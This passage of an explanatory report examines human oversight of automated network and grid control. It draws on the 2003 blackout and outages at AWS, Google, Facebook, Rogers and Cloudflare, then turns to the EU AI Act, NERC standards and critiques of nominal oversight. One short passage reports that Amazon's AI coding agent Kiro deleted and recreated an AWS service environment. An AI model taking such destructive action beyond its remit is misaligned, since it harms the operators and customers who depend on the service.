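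Triggers are most useful when they respond to early signs. Enlit reports that the Iberian panel wants indicators that reveal a weakened grid before the next fault, and suitable alarm settings for rapid changes in voltage. An alarm based on how fast a value is changing can sound earlier than one based on the size of the change. For example, if a router is 70% full and its load is growing by five percentage points per minute, an alarm set at 90% will sound in four minutes, two minutes before the router is full. An alarm that projects the trend could sound immediately, with six minutes left. It would also produce more false alarms, because many sudden increases stop on their own.

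### Fewer alarms, in order of importance

During the 2003 blackout, MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, had working alarms but missed what they meant. An alarm showed that a circuit breaker had opened, but staff had to look up which line the breaker belonged to and sometimes search again to find out whether the line was important. At about 15:00, MISO's analysis software also listed several hundred possible overloads.

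If there were 300 of these and each took ten seconds to read, an operator would have needed 50 minutes of the available hour to read them all. Software could have ranked them by likely damage and urgency, letting her read the ten worst first, in under two minutes. It could also have combined the breaker alarms into one message naming the line that had failed.

The task force's account is good evidence that long lists and unclear alarms delay people, but weaker evidence of how much a better list would have helped, since nobody tested one on the same events. Ranking can also place an important warning too low if it depends on incomplete information, just as sorting proposals by risk can. Operators therefore need access to the full list, and engineers should check after each incident whether the ranking put the right alarms first.

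### Authority to act without asking

Consultation uses time that an operator may not have. At 15:35 on the day of the 2003 blackout, a neighbouring network company, AEP, asked the regional coordinator PJM to begin arranging lower power transfers to protect a line it shared with FirstEnergy. The two were still discussing their options when the line failed at 15:41. A faster agreement would not have solved the problem, because the procedure they were using was unsuitable, as the task force later found. But the six minutes that had passed since AEP's request equalled a quarter of the time that then remained before the Sammis-Star line disconnected.

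A company can avoid some of this delay by deciding in advance which actions an operator may take alone. In the router example, she might be allowed to move traffic or postpone updates on her own, but have to consult an engineer before restarting the second router. If she needed five minutes to reach a manager before moving the traffic, her response would take 15 minutes instead of ten, and the router would fill up before she finished.

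Operators can make little use of their authority to act if they do not know that action is necessary. FirstEnergy's operators already had the authority to relieve dangerous overloads but never used it, largely because they did not understand the state of their own grid.

### Drills with a stopwatch

FirstEnergy's operators had learned mainly on the job. They had never experienced a major disturbance, and the company gave them no simulator training in recognising one. The task force believes this contributed to their slow response. It cannot say how many minutes training would have saved, because the operators also had no working alarms.

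The Iberian panel recommends regular joint drills for transmission companies, local distribution companies and power producers, partly to test their response times. Joint drills matter because delays often occur between organisations. A control-room crew may take two minutes to decide that a power station should change its output, then spend another five finding the right person to call.

The NRC wants repeated demonstrations of complex actions, such as those that need several people to work in a fixed order. Repetition gives staff practice and reveals changes that have made an old time estimate wrong. In a telecom network, a new login procedure might add three minutes to a repair that used to take ten. A drill would reveal this, provided the crew had to log in as they would during a real fault.

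Companies should record the time for each step as well as the total. If a crew takes 15 minutes to repair the router fault and spends nine of them looking for the cause, faster switching equipment will hardly help, and better diagnostic software will not help if those nine minutes are spent waiting for a manager's permission. The results should also include crews that failed to finish, because leaving them out would make the average look better and remove the slow cases the margin is meant to cover.

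## Whether the override works when the network is failing

An operator who finds the right remedy in time still has to apply it to the equipment. She does this through the management path, the connections and tools that staff use to reach and command the network. If that path runs over the network that has failed, she may have no way to send her commands. Commands that do get through may still achieve little if the automation has left the network in a state that the usual tools cannot repair.

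### How AWS's automation erased an address

Broken repair tools slowed engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, during its outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. A program connecting to DynamoDB first looks up its numerical address in DNS, the internet's address book. Hundreds of load balancers distribute DynamoDB's traffic in each region, and software updates the DNS records as the balancers fail, recover or gain capacity.

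AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that this software has two components. The Planner checks the load balancers and writes plans that set how much traffic each should receive. The Enactor applies the plans to DNS. Three copies of the Enactor run independently so the others can keep working if one fails.

On the night of the outage, one Enactor in the Northern Virginia region fell far behind the others. It had checked only once, at the start, that its plan was newer than the one in force. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another Enactor had applied a much newer plan and was deleting old ones. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other Enactor then deleted that old plan as out of date, although it was now in use, and this removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

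The next plan should have repaired this within moments, but it could not be applied. In a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that each update also saves a pointer to the plan it replaces, so that staff can quickly return to it. The software could not handle a pointer to a plan that no longer existed, so this rollback feature stopped all the Enactors from applying another update. The blog Surfing Complexity (2025) lists five mechanisms that contributed to the failure, all meant to improve reliability, including the extra Enactors and the clean-up.

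### The engineers' repair

The address disappeared at 11:48 PM Pacific time, and engineers identified DNS as the source of the outage at 12:38 AM, 50 minutes later. Howard's team had received hundreds of alarms and took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly to the cause. The plans also had long machine-generated identifiers, which tired people found hard to tell apart.

The team had practised for an Enactor that could not make progress, but many of the team's repair tools needed a working Enactor. Engineers therefore repaired some of the tools first, finishing by 1:15 AM, and restored all the records at 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after the address disappeared. Howard believes they could have restored the records without those tools, but more slowly.

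Other AWS teams use DynamoDB to coordinate copies of a program, but the DynamoDB team avoided this for the Enactor because it might need the Enactor to recover DynamoDB. The team thus avoided a circular dependency, in which a repair needs the thing it is meant to repair, but it missed another one in its own tools.

Customers had a similar problem. Until 1:25 AM, many of them had trouble signing in to the console they use to manage their AWS systems, so a customer who wanted to move a service to another region might not have been able to start the move.

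### Two later failures

Restoring DynamoDB set off another failure. AWS rents out virtual servers through its EC2 service, whose management software has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was down. When it returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that requests timed out before it could complete them, and the retries added to the queue.

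An invented example shows why such a system may never recover by itself. Suppose the software handles 100 requests per second and each request expires after 300 seconds. If 70,000 arrive at once, it completes 30,000 in time and the other 40,000 expire. Their retries join the queue behind the expired requests, which take 400 seconds to clear, so the retries expire as well. If engineers instead admit at most 20,000 at a time, each batch takes at most 200 seconds, and the software completes all 70,000 in under 12 minutes.

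AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, taking care not to make matters worse. At 4:14 AM they limited the incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which emptied the queues, and by 5:28 AM the software had renewed every lease.

New servers then had to wait for their network settings. Automatic health checks tested some of them too early, got no response, and removed load balancers from service although the equipment was healthy. As the results alternated between failure and success, the checking system became overloaded and triggered automatic failover, which removed more capacity. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic failover, and the healthy equipment returned to service.

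This was a good use of an override. The automation was applying its rule to misleading evidence, and the engineers understood why the evidence was misleading. They also had a switch that stopped only the harmful function. But they didn't use it until two hours and 44 minutes after the first detection, so a working switch does not guarantee a quick override.

### Google, Facebook and Rogers

Google's engineers lost their diagnostic tools during a network failure on 2 June 2019. According to Google Cloud (2019), a bug and two wrong settings caused maintenance software to stop the network's control software at several sites, when it should have stopped certain programs at one site. The network ran normally for a few minutes without its control software, then withdrew routes between some sites, and the remaining links became congested. Engineers received an alert within two minutes.

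The tools Google's engineers needed to find the cause shared the congested network with customer traffic, which could crowd them out. Google's backup plans, which included sending engineers to specially protected buildings and giving less important traffic lower priority, worked but took time. The engineers halted the maintenance software at 13:01, 76 minutes after the outage began.

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. Facebook (2021) reports that its DNS servers, unable to reach the data centres, then withdrew themselves from the internet, which broke many of the internal tools that engineers used to investigate outages.

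The engineers needed a way into the data centres that did not use the backbone, the company's long-distance network. Facebook had a separate "out-of-band" network for emergencies, but that was also down, and the company did not explain why. Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even with physical access.

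A 2022 outage at the Canadian network company Rogers cut off its own staff's telephones as well as service to more than 12 million customers. At 4:43 AM on 8 July, staff deleted a filter from the routers that distribute traffic to the core of the network. These routers then sent the core routers more routing information than they could process, and the core routers crashed. The consultants Xona Partners investigated the outage for the CRTC, Canada's telecom regulator, in *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024).

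To reverse the deletion, Rogers' staff needed to reach the routers, read the error logs and talk to one another. The management network ran over the core that had crashed, and the control room had no backup connection through another company. Most employees used Rogers' own mobile and internet services. Nearly five hours into the outage, the company was sending SIM cards from competing networks to its remote sites so that staff there could make calls.

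Without the logs, staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. They had made several changes that night and did not know which one to reverse, so they concentrated on the core routers that had crashed, although the fault was in the routers flooding them with traffic. Better access would have shortened the search, but Xona Partners' account suggests that making fewer changes at once would also have helped.

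The deletion had not required a laboratory test or senior approval. It was part of the sixth phase of an upgrade that Rogers had first rated as high risk. The company's risk software lowered the rating to "low" because the earlier phases had gone well, but success with some changes is poor evidence that a different one is safe.

### An outage in 2026, and the time it takes to restore a network

There is still little public evidence about outages caused by AI agents. The Decoder relays a report that in December 2025 Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" of an AWS service. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for the incident, and AWS's list of public outage summaries does not include it.

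An ordinary automated task caused a much better documented outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe a new task that was meant to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. A bug made it treat every customer's blocks as ready for deletion. Cloudflare had written the task as part of a programme to replace risky manual changes with safer automated ones.

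The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer found it and shut it down. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about two and a half more hours, so the override probably saved three-quarters of the blocks. But it did not restore the blocks already withdrawn. Many customers could restore their own through Cloudflare's website. For about 300 blocks, the task had also removed the settings that connect them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send those settings to every machine at the edge of the network.

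The table divides four of the outages at the point where staff found the cause. (Facebook's account does not give the times.)

| Outage | From start to finding the cause | From finding the cause to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, address records only | 50 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| Google | 1 hour 16 minutes | 3 hours 9 minutes |
| Cloudflare | 50 minutes | 4 hours 17 minutes |
| Rogers | about 14 hours | about 12 hours |

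In three of the four outages, restoration took at least twice as long as finding the cause. A company that invests only in a faster stop button would therefore still have most of the downtime in such an outage.

### A management path that survives the outage

After the outage, Rogers built a management network with its own equipment and connections. It also connected its control room and other important sites through outside companies and gave everyone on its incident teams SIM cards from other carriers. The CRTC's *General Information* page on the outage lists a July 2026 letter in which Rogers says it had carried out all of Xona Partners' recommended measures by July 2025.

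Such a path needs more than a separate cable. Suppose both routers in the earlier city example fail at night, while the engineer who knows them is at home. She has to receive the call, connect to the management network, log in, find the router's address, open its control port, and read its logs. If each of these six steps has a 95% chance of working during a major outage, independently of the others, she gets through all six about 74% of the time. If any step requires the failed network, she can't get through. At Facebook, many of the tools had to look up names, which required the failed network.

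A company can find these dependencies by listing each step, what it needs, and what that needs in turn. The login might depend on a server that depends on DNS, which depends on the backbone. Each chain has to end in something that works without the main network, such as an address list stored on the engineer's laptop or a login the router can check by itself.

A cheaper measure is to reserve capacity on the main network for management traffic. This would have helped Google, whose network was congested, but not Rogers, whose core routers had stopped working.

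### A stop that works without the automation

Many control loops process a stop command like any other message, so a loop that is stuck halfway through a cycle may never read it. It is safer to stop the loop from outside by withdrawing the credentials it uses to send commands. The equipment then rejects its commands, whatever state the loop is in. The stop has to reach every copy of the software, because a single active Enactor could have continued to change AWS's records.

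Another method is to let a loop act only while it holds a valid permit, which a separate service might renew every ten minutes. To stop the loop, the operator tells the service not to renew the permit, which then expires within ten minutes even if nobody can reach the loop. However, a fault in the renewal service stops every loop that depends on it, possibly during a storm, when the company needs them most.

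Staff also need a way to do the automation's work by hand. Stopping the Enactors could not have restored DynamoDB's address, because someone still had to write a correct record into DNS. A tool for this should send its change directly to DNS, and engineers should be able to read the plan names.

### Safe states and limited scope

A safe state is one that the network can hold without further decisions, such as its last known good configuration. Stopping the automation does not by itself put the network into a safe state. If AWS had frozen its records a minute after the deletion, it would have preserved an empty address.

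The company therefore has to save good configurations regularly, keep them outside the system that might fail, and make sure each copy is complete. Google had not done this well enough in 2019, so when its control software stopped, several sites lost their configuration data and engineers had to rebuild it before service could recover. Google planned to store the data at each site afterward, and expected this to cut recovery time to about a tenth. As of February 2026, Cloudflare was building a system that saves snapshots of its settings and can quickly restore a good one, but it was not yet in use.

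A safe state also has to last long enough for staff to repair the fault. Google had designed its network to "fail static", meaning that it keeps using its existing routes when the control software becomes unavailable. The network ran this way for several minutes, but engineers needed 76 minutes just to find the cause. Google promised to extend the period so that staff could repair such a fault before customers noticed.

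An action that is safe for one device may be harmful when every device takes it. If one Facebook site loses contact with the data centres, it makes sense for its DNS servers to withdraw, because servers elsewhere can answer. When the servers at every site withdrew at once, nobody could look up Facebook's addresses, although the DNS servers still worked. A rule that some servers must always stay available might have kept a few of the engineers' tools working.

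Partial operation can also be worse than a complete stop. Rogers' radio masts kept transmitting while the core was down. As a result, many phones stayed connected to a network that could not complete their calls instead of switching to a competitor's network for emergency calls. Turning off the masts might have helped those callers, but it would have cut off the few who still got through on Rogers' older 2G and 3G networks.

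Limiting the scope of each system makes human intervention easier during a failure, because more of the network stays available for the repair. AWS is dividing DynamoDB into independent cells, each with its own DNS name and management software. Rogers planned to spend 261 million Canadian dollars on separate core networks for its mobile and fixed-line customers. Xona Partners expects separate cores to contain failures better but to cost more and be more complex to run, and notes that many large companies use one core for both services.

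Overrides also need a limited scope. AWS's engineers were able to disable one kind of failover at 9:36 AM without stopping the rest of the automation. If they could only have stopped all of it, they might reasonably have waited longer.

### Changes that revert unless somebody confirms them

Some configuration changes disconnect the engineer from the router they would need to reach to undo them. A router can guard against this by restoring its old configuration unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time.

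Suppose an engineer changes the routing on one of the two city routers. The router saves its current configuration, applies the new one and starts a ten-minute timer. She opens a new connection to the router, because an existing one might survive a change that blocks new ones, and checks that customers' traffic is flowing. If both checks succeed, she sends a confirmation and the change becomes permanent. If the change has cut her off, no confirmation arrives, and the router restores the old configuration when the timer runs out. This works without any management path because the timer and the saved configuration are on the router itself.

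The timer has to be longer than the fault takes to appear. If the engineer confirms the change after one minute and the router runs out of memory after five, the mechanism does not reverse it. A longer timer catches more faults but prolongs the outage when the change is bad. The timer can also reverse a good change if the engineer is called away before confirming it.

Rogers had not set up this kind of automatic reversal on its core routers or on the routers where staff deleted the filter. Xona Partners say it is unclear whether it would have helped on the routers where the filter was deleted. The first core equipment began to fail within two minutes of the deletion, so a careful engineer with ten minutes to confirm the change would probably have had reason not to. But restoring the filter might not have revived core routers that had already crashed. Rogers later introduced automatic reversal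 on its core routers.

Software can use the same method for its own changes, provided that the confirmation comes from a separate source. An Enactor that had just applied the old plan would have confirmed it, since it would have recorded the update as successful. A separate program that tried to connect to DynamoDB would have found no address and withheld the confirmation. Even then, the system could return to the old plan only if that plan still existed, and at AWS a clean-up task was deleting old plans.

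### Returning to automatic control

AWS finished disabling its DNS automation in every region at 5:38 AM, more than three hours after it had restored the records in Virginia. Howard says engineers knew by then that there was a timing fault but not exactly what it was. The fault could have occurred in any region at any time, so they chose to "freeze the world in place". Existing records kept working, but AWS could not easily add capacity.

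Engineers took eight days to return fully to automatic control. By 22 October they had corrected the fault and tested the fix with a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach. The model indicated that the original design had been sound and that later changes had introduced the fault. They installed the fix in one region on 24 October and had the automation running again everywhere by 28 October.

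Other companies can follow the same order. Staff first correct the cause, then check that the automation's data matches the real network, because people may have changed settings by hand while the automation was off. In the base-station example, a loop that still holds yesterday's power settings might undo the operator's repair as soon as it restarts. Next, the loop can run without permission to act, so that staff can compare its proposals with what they would do. If the proposals look right, the company lets the loop act in one area and watches the results before extending it.

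Customers' traffic also has to return in an orderly way. Facebook's data centres had been using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and engineers feared that a sudden return could damage electrical systems or cause new crashes, so they increased the load gradually. Rogers limited how quickly phones could reconnect, a lesson from an earlier outage in April 2021. At Google, some private connections between customers and the cloud stayed down for about 20 minutes after the main recovery in three regions, because staff had to take the control software for those connections out of a state meant to protect them from bad changes. A protective state therefore also needs a known procedure for leaving it.

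### The risks of emergency access and of stopping

An emergency path that lets staff bypass the normal controls would let an attacker do the same. An outsider with a stolen password or an employee with a grievance could shut down a network faster through this path than through any other.

Facebook accepted that its security had slowed the repair in 2021 but still considered it worthwhile, because it provides protection every day and such outages should be rare. This reasoning is persuasive for a social network but less so for a company whose customers need its network to call an ambulance, since each extra hour of outage may lead to deaths.

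A company can reduce the risk without making the path useless. It can keep the emergency passwords sealed, let each one work for only an hour, and alert the security team whenever somebody uses one. It can also let everyone on duty read the logs through the path but require two people to agree on any change. But every safeguard adds a step that has to work during an outage. For example, two people who must agree on a change can't make it if their telephones are dead and they have no other way to reach each other.

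Staff may also not know whether an outage is an accident or an attack. A little over an hour after the filter was deleted, Rogers' technology chief warned his counterparts at two competitors about possible cyberattacks. A company that planned to relax its security during outages would do so when it could not rule out an attack. It is better to set the emergency rules beforehand and not change them during the incident.

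Stopping automation has its own drawbacks. While automatic failover was disabled, from 9:36 AM to 2:09 PM, AWS had less protection against a real failure of a group of data centres. The risk was reasonable because failover had been removing healthy equipment, but it would not have been if the health checks had been right. While the DNS automation was off, staff also had to watch for failed load balancers that the software would normally have handled.

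How long a company can leave a loop off depends on what the loop does. A loop that saves energy at night can stay off for weeks, with a higher electricity bill as the result. A loop that balances supply and demand on a power grid may need a replacement within seconds, so the safest override there is often to switch to a simpler controller.

### Testing the emergency path

Facebook regularly ran "storm" drills, in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, and it credits them with the smooth restart in 2021. But it had never simulated the loss of the entire backbone, which was the failure that kept engineers from getting in, so the drills had tested the restart more thoroughly than engineers' access.

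Rogers also held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that staff lacked outside telephones or that the control room had no backup connection. Afterwards it ran tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. In such an exercise, someone can say "I log in to the router" without finding out that the login fails. Xona Partners recommend going further than tabletop exercises wherever possible.

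Google promised in 2019 to test its emergency tools against this kind of network failure and to add similar disasters to its continuous testing. AWS had no established procedure for recovering its server leases and is now building tests of that process. Neither announcement includes results, so neither is evidence of how well the emergency tools or the recovery process now work.

After two global outages in late 2025, Cloudflare made emergency ("break glass") access a priority and set out to change its procedures and remove circular dependencies. In spring 2026, it announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented those outages. According to a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Code Orange* (2026), Cloudflare uses automation to keep the emergency paths working and drills to give engineers the "muscle memory" to use them under pressure.

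Automated checks and drills reveal different faults. Suppose the emergency connection at each site has a 2% chance of breaking each month, for instance because a SIM card expires, and nobody notices until the next test. If the company tests once a year, about 11% of these connections will be broken on an average day. If software tests every connection once a week, the figure falls to about 0.2%. A drill can reveal problems that these automated tests would miss, such as the only engineer who knows the password being on holiday.

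To find out whether the override works, the company has to let people try it in a realistic drill. The crew would lose its normal network access, office telephones and usual tools without being told in advance which ones. It would then have to stop a control loop, restore a saved configuration on spare equipment, and hand control back to the software. Using spare equipment protects customers if the drill goes wrong. But spare equipment in a laboratory may be easier to reach than a router in a locked building 300 kilometres away, so each drill should also open the real emergency connection to a few working sites, if only to read their logs.

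## Whether the person in charge has real authority and fair responsibility

An operator may notice an error in time and have a working override, yet hesitate because she doesn't know whether she is allowed to use it or what will happen to her if she is wrong. Her employer can also give her the formal power to refuse a change but not enough time to judge it, then blame her for accepting it. Laws and operating rules settle part of this, mainly the European Union's AI Act and the mandatory standards for North American power grids.

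### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, is mostly about design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". Just freezing the software might not leave the system in a safe state, as the AWS outage showed.

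Article 14 requires oversight measures to match a system's risks, autonomy and context, so a network company could rely on supervision or preset limits instead of having a person approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a result before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026, gives the company that uses the system its own duties. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the company has reason to think using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. Article 26 does not specify whether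 the operator on duty may order the suspension herself.

The company must also report serious incidents immediately. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these include a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Because the disruption must be irreversible, an outage like the one at Rogers, which engineers ended in about a day, might count only if it also led to a death or another listed harm.

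No network company has to meet these duties yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only the one on quality management had appeared.

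Systems in use before 2 December 2027 will stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their systems comply. A private network company therefore has a reason to install a system before the 2027 deadline and then avoid redesigning it, even if a redesign would make it easier to oversee.

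### Which network software counts as high-risk

The European Commission's draft guidelines set three conditions, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The AI must be intended as a safety component. It must serve the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. And the company using it must have been designated a "critical entity" by its government under a separate directive. The same software falls outside the category if the company using it lacks that designation.

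Most of the automation that telecom companies use would probably fail the first condition. The draft guidelines define a safety component as one that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example, and excludes AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets. The base-station loop that restores coverage to a suburb and software that moves a city's traffic between routers both look like optimisation.

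This fits awkwardly with the reason the category exists. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's explanation that failures of these systems may endanger life and health on a large scale. A badly optimised network can do that by cutting off emergency calls, without damaging any equipment.

The draft guidelines' examples for electricity are hard to tell apart. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability or shutdown, but not if the anomalies are for an operator to check, because it then only adds to the operator's information. The draft also excludes software that warns the control room of a coming outage, partly because it does not act by itself. Yet Cuatrecasas, another law firm, reports that under the same guidelines a high-risk system remains high-risk even with human involvement, because only its intended purpose counts. A company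 buying a grid assistant could find support for classifying it either way.

Two further kinds of system fall outside Article 14. The Act defines AI as software that infers how to produce its output, so a protective relay that trips at a fixed threshold probably doesn't qualify. Railways are not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. AI built into rail systems can still be high-risk under the product rules, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements for those products, including human oversight, to rail legislation.

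### Authority to act on the North American grid

The grid standards cover the control room, whether or not it uses AI. NERC, the organisation that writes them, calls the network company a "transmission operator" and the person on duty a "system operator". NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6, the version current in May 2025) requires the company to act to keep its part of the grid reliable, either directly or by issuing operating instructions, which NERC's glossary defines as commands from the staff responsible for real-time operation. Power stations and local distribution companies must obey these instructions, even when doing so costs them money, unless obeying is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

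NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standards and Definitions*, a 2015 filing, placed a similar duty on the regional coordinators that oversee several companies.

The operator's power to cut off customers comes from another standard, EOP-011, on emergency operations. It requires companies to plan for manual load shedding that operators can carry out fast enough to deal with the emergency, which FirstEnergy could not do in 2003. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board lists version 4 as in force from 1 April 2025. Ontario is introducing the same version in stages, and IESO (2026), the province's grid operator, lists 1 March 2027 for the first two requirements.

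TOP-001-6 also requires the company to let operators approve planned outages and maintenance of its control equipment, monitoring systems and communication channels. The company must tell its regional coordinator and affected neighbours when any of these has an unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more. A telecom company could require the same approval, so that nobody takes down the management path for maintenance while an operator is relying on it.

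The person who holds these powers needs a certificate. NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires operators at transmission companies to show competence in five areas, including emergency operations, voltage control, and protection and control. None of the five is specifically about judging an AI system's recommendations. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* adds a systematic training programme.

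Someone without a certificate may work at a control position only under the direct supervision of a certified operator, who has "ultimate responsibility" for the work. This is reasonable for a trainee because the operator can question the trainee and slow them down. If a company treated an AI agent the same way, the operator would be responsible for thousands of actions she had no chance to discuss.

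### Guidance from cyber security agencies

In December 2025, the American agency CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, for example by opening circuit breakers or running pumps.

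The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety and to stay involved in important decisions. They advise against letting large language models make safety decisions. They also recommend training staff to question the AI's output, preserving the manual skills needed when the AI fails, and building in failsafes that let the process continue without it. The advice addresses several of Bainbridge's concerns, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

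### Four points of comparison

| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | North American grid standards | Cyber security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may override | People the company assigns, with "authority" left undefined | Certified operators, whose instructions other companies must normally obey | People the company chooses |
| Training | Required, without set content | Certificate and training programme required | Recommended, including manual skills |
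| Protection for acting in good faith | None in Articles 14 and 26 | None in the standards on operations and credentials | None |
| Testing the override | No regular drill in Articles 14 and 26 | Data links every 90 days, backup control room every year | Recommended |

The grid standards are the strongest on authority and training because they name the position, the certificate and the people who must obey. They are also the most specific about testing. TOP-001-6 requires companies to test the backup data links of their main control room at least every 90 days, and to start repairs within two hours if a test fails. EOP-008 requires a yearly test of the plan for losing the control room. These tests show whether operators can still see and command the grid, but not whether an operator would notice that automation was wrong and stop it.

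There is still no settled way to test human oversight under the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a system has a stop button and a person trained to press it, but only a trial, for instance with planted faults, would show how often that person presses it when she should. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who study power, rail and air traffic, find that existing tools for assessing AI under the Act still need adapting to critical systems.

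All three are weakest at protecting the individual. The grid standards place their duties on companies, so the company is responsible for a breach, but they do not stop an employer from dismissing an operator or a customer from suing her. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended that lawmakers and regulators shield operators who shed load under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, and state publicly that such an action is not a sign of failure.

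Shedding about 2.4% of the demand affected by that blackout could have averted it. If the cut and the blackout lasted equally long, and the cut was sure to work, shedding load would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a blackout was above 2.4%. An operator who puts the chance at 20% should therefore cut the power. But four times out of five there would have been no blackout anyway, and people will see only that she disconnected thousands of homes for no visible reason. If she waits and the grid collapses, the blame will be spread across several companies. So an operator without protection has a personal reason to wait that the public does not share.

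### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She named the problem after the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's explanation is a mismatch between who controls an automated system and who is held responsible for it. Designers, managers, suppliers and software all shape what the system does, but the public and the courts still look for a person who was at the controls. The operator is the easiest to find because she was there, her name is in the log, and with hindsight there was usually something she could have done. Blame can fall on her without anyone intending it.

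One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut and reduced the emergency cooling. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. In both cases, people made serious mistakes that the design had helped to produce. Elish objects that much of the blame stayed with the people.

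A few well-known accidents can't show how often Elish's pattern occurs, and not all of the network failures described earlier fit it. AWS attributed its 2025 outage to a software defect. Xona Partners blamed Rogers' design and procedures more than the staff who deleted the filter. The dispute over Amazon's coding tool Kiro comes closer to the pattern. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which shifts attention from the agent that deleted the environment to whoever set its permissions. This explanation may be accurate, but it also benefits Amazon, which sells the agent.

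The risk is probably greatest where a company keeps a person in the loop mainly to have someone on record as accepting each change. The approval log then records that the person approved thousands of changes, but not how little information they had for each decision.

### Oversight that makes a flawed system acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, shifts the criticism from the accident to the earlier decision to install the system. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in areas such as criminal justice and welfare.

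Green argues that people cannot do what most of these policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning do not reliably help. Green then argues that requiring such oversight anyway gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting an otherwise indefensible algorithm by saying that a person makes the final decision, and the supplier can say that its product only gives advice. When the system does harm, both can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error. On this argument, a weak safeguard may be worse than none, because without it the agency might have rejected the algorithm.

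Green would therefore put the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it.

The Commission's draft examples for the power grid suggest that this criticism has some force outside government offices too. A tool that warns of outages is exempt from the high-risk rules partly because an operator decides what to do with the warning, yet those rules would have required the company to train and support her. Another justification for the exemption is that the tool is only one of several precautions and a false warning does not itself cause an outage. But that does not cover a missed warning, which automation bias can make more dangerous.

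Mitchell and colleagues argue that governance frameworks for AI agents list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they can realistically do it at each decision. They also argue that nearly all the work of oversight falls on users, who are told to check the output but have few means of doing so.

Green's argument is less damaging for networks than for courts or welfare offices, because network companies can collect the evidence that Green wants before adoption. It is often hard to tell whether a judge was right to depart from a risk score, but a network company can usually find out within hours whether a routing change was bad. It can also plant faults to measure how many its operators catch. Green's criticism still applies in full to a company that relies on human oversight without collecting this evidence.

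### Whether naming a responsible person improves the tools

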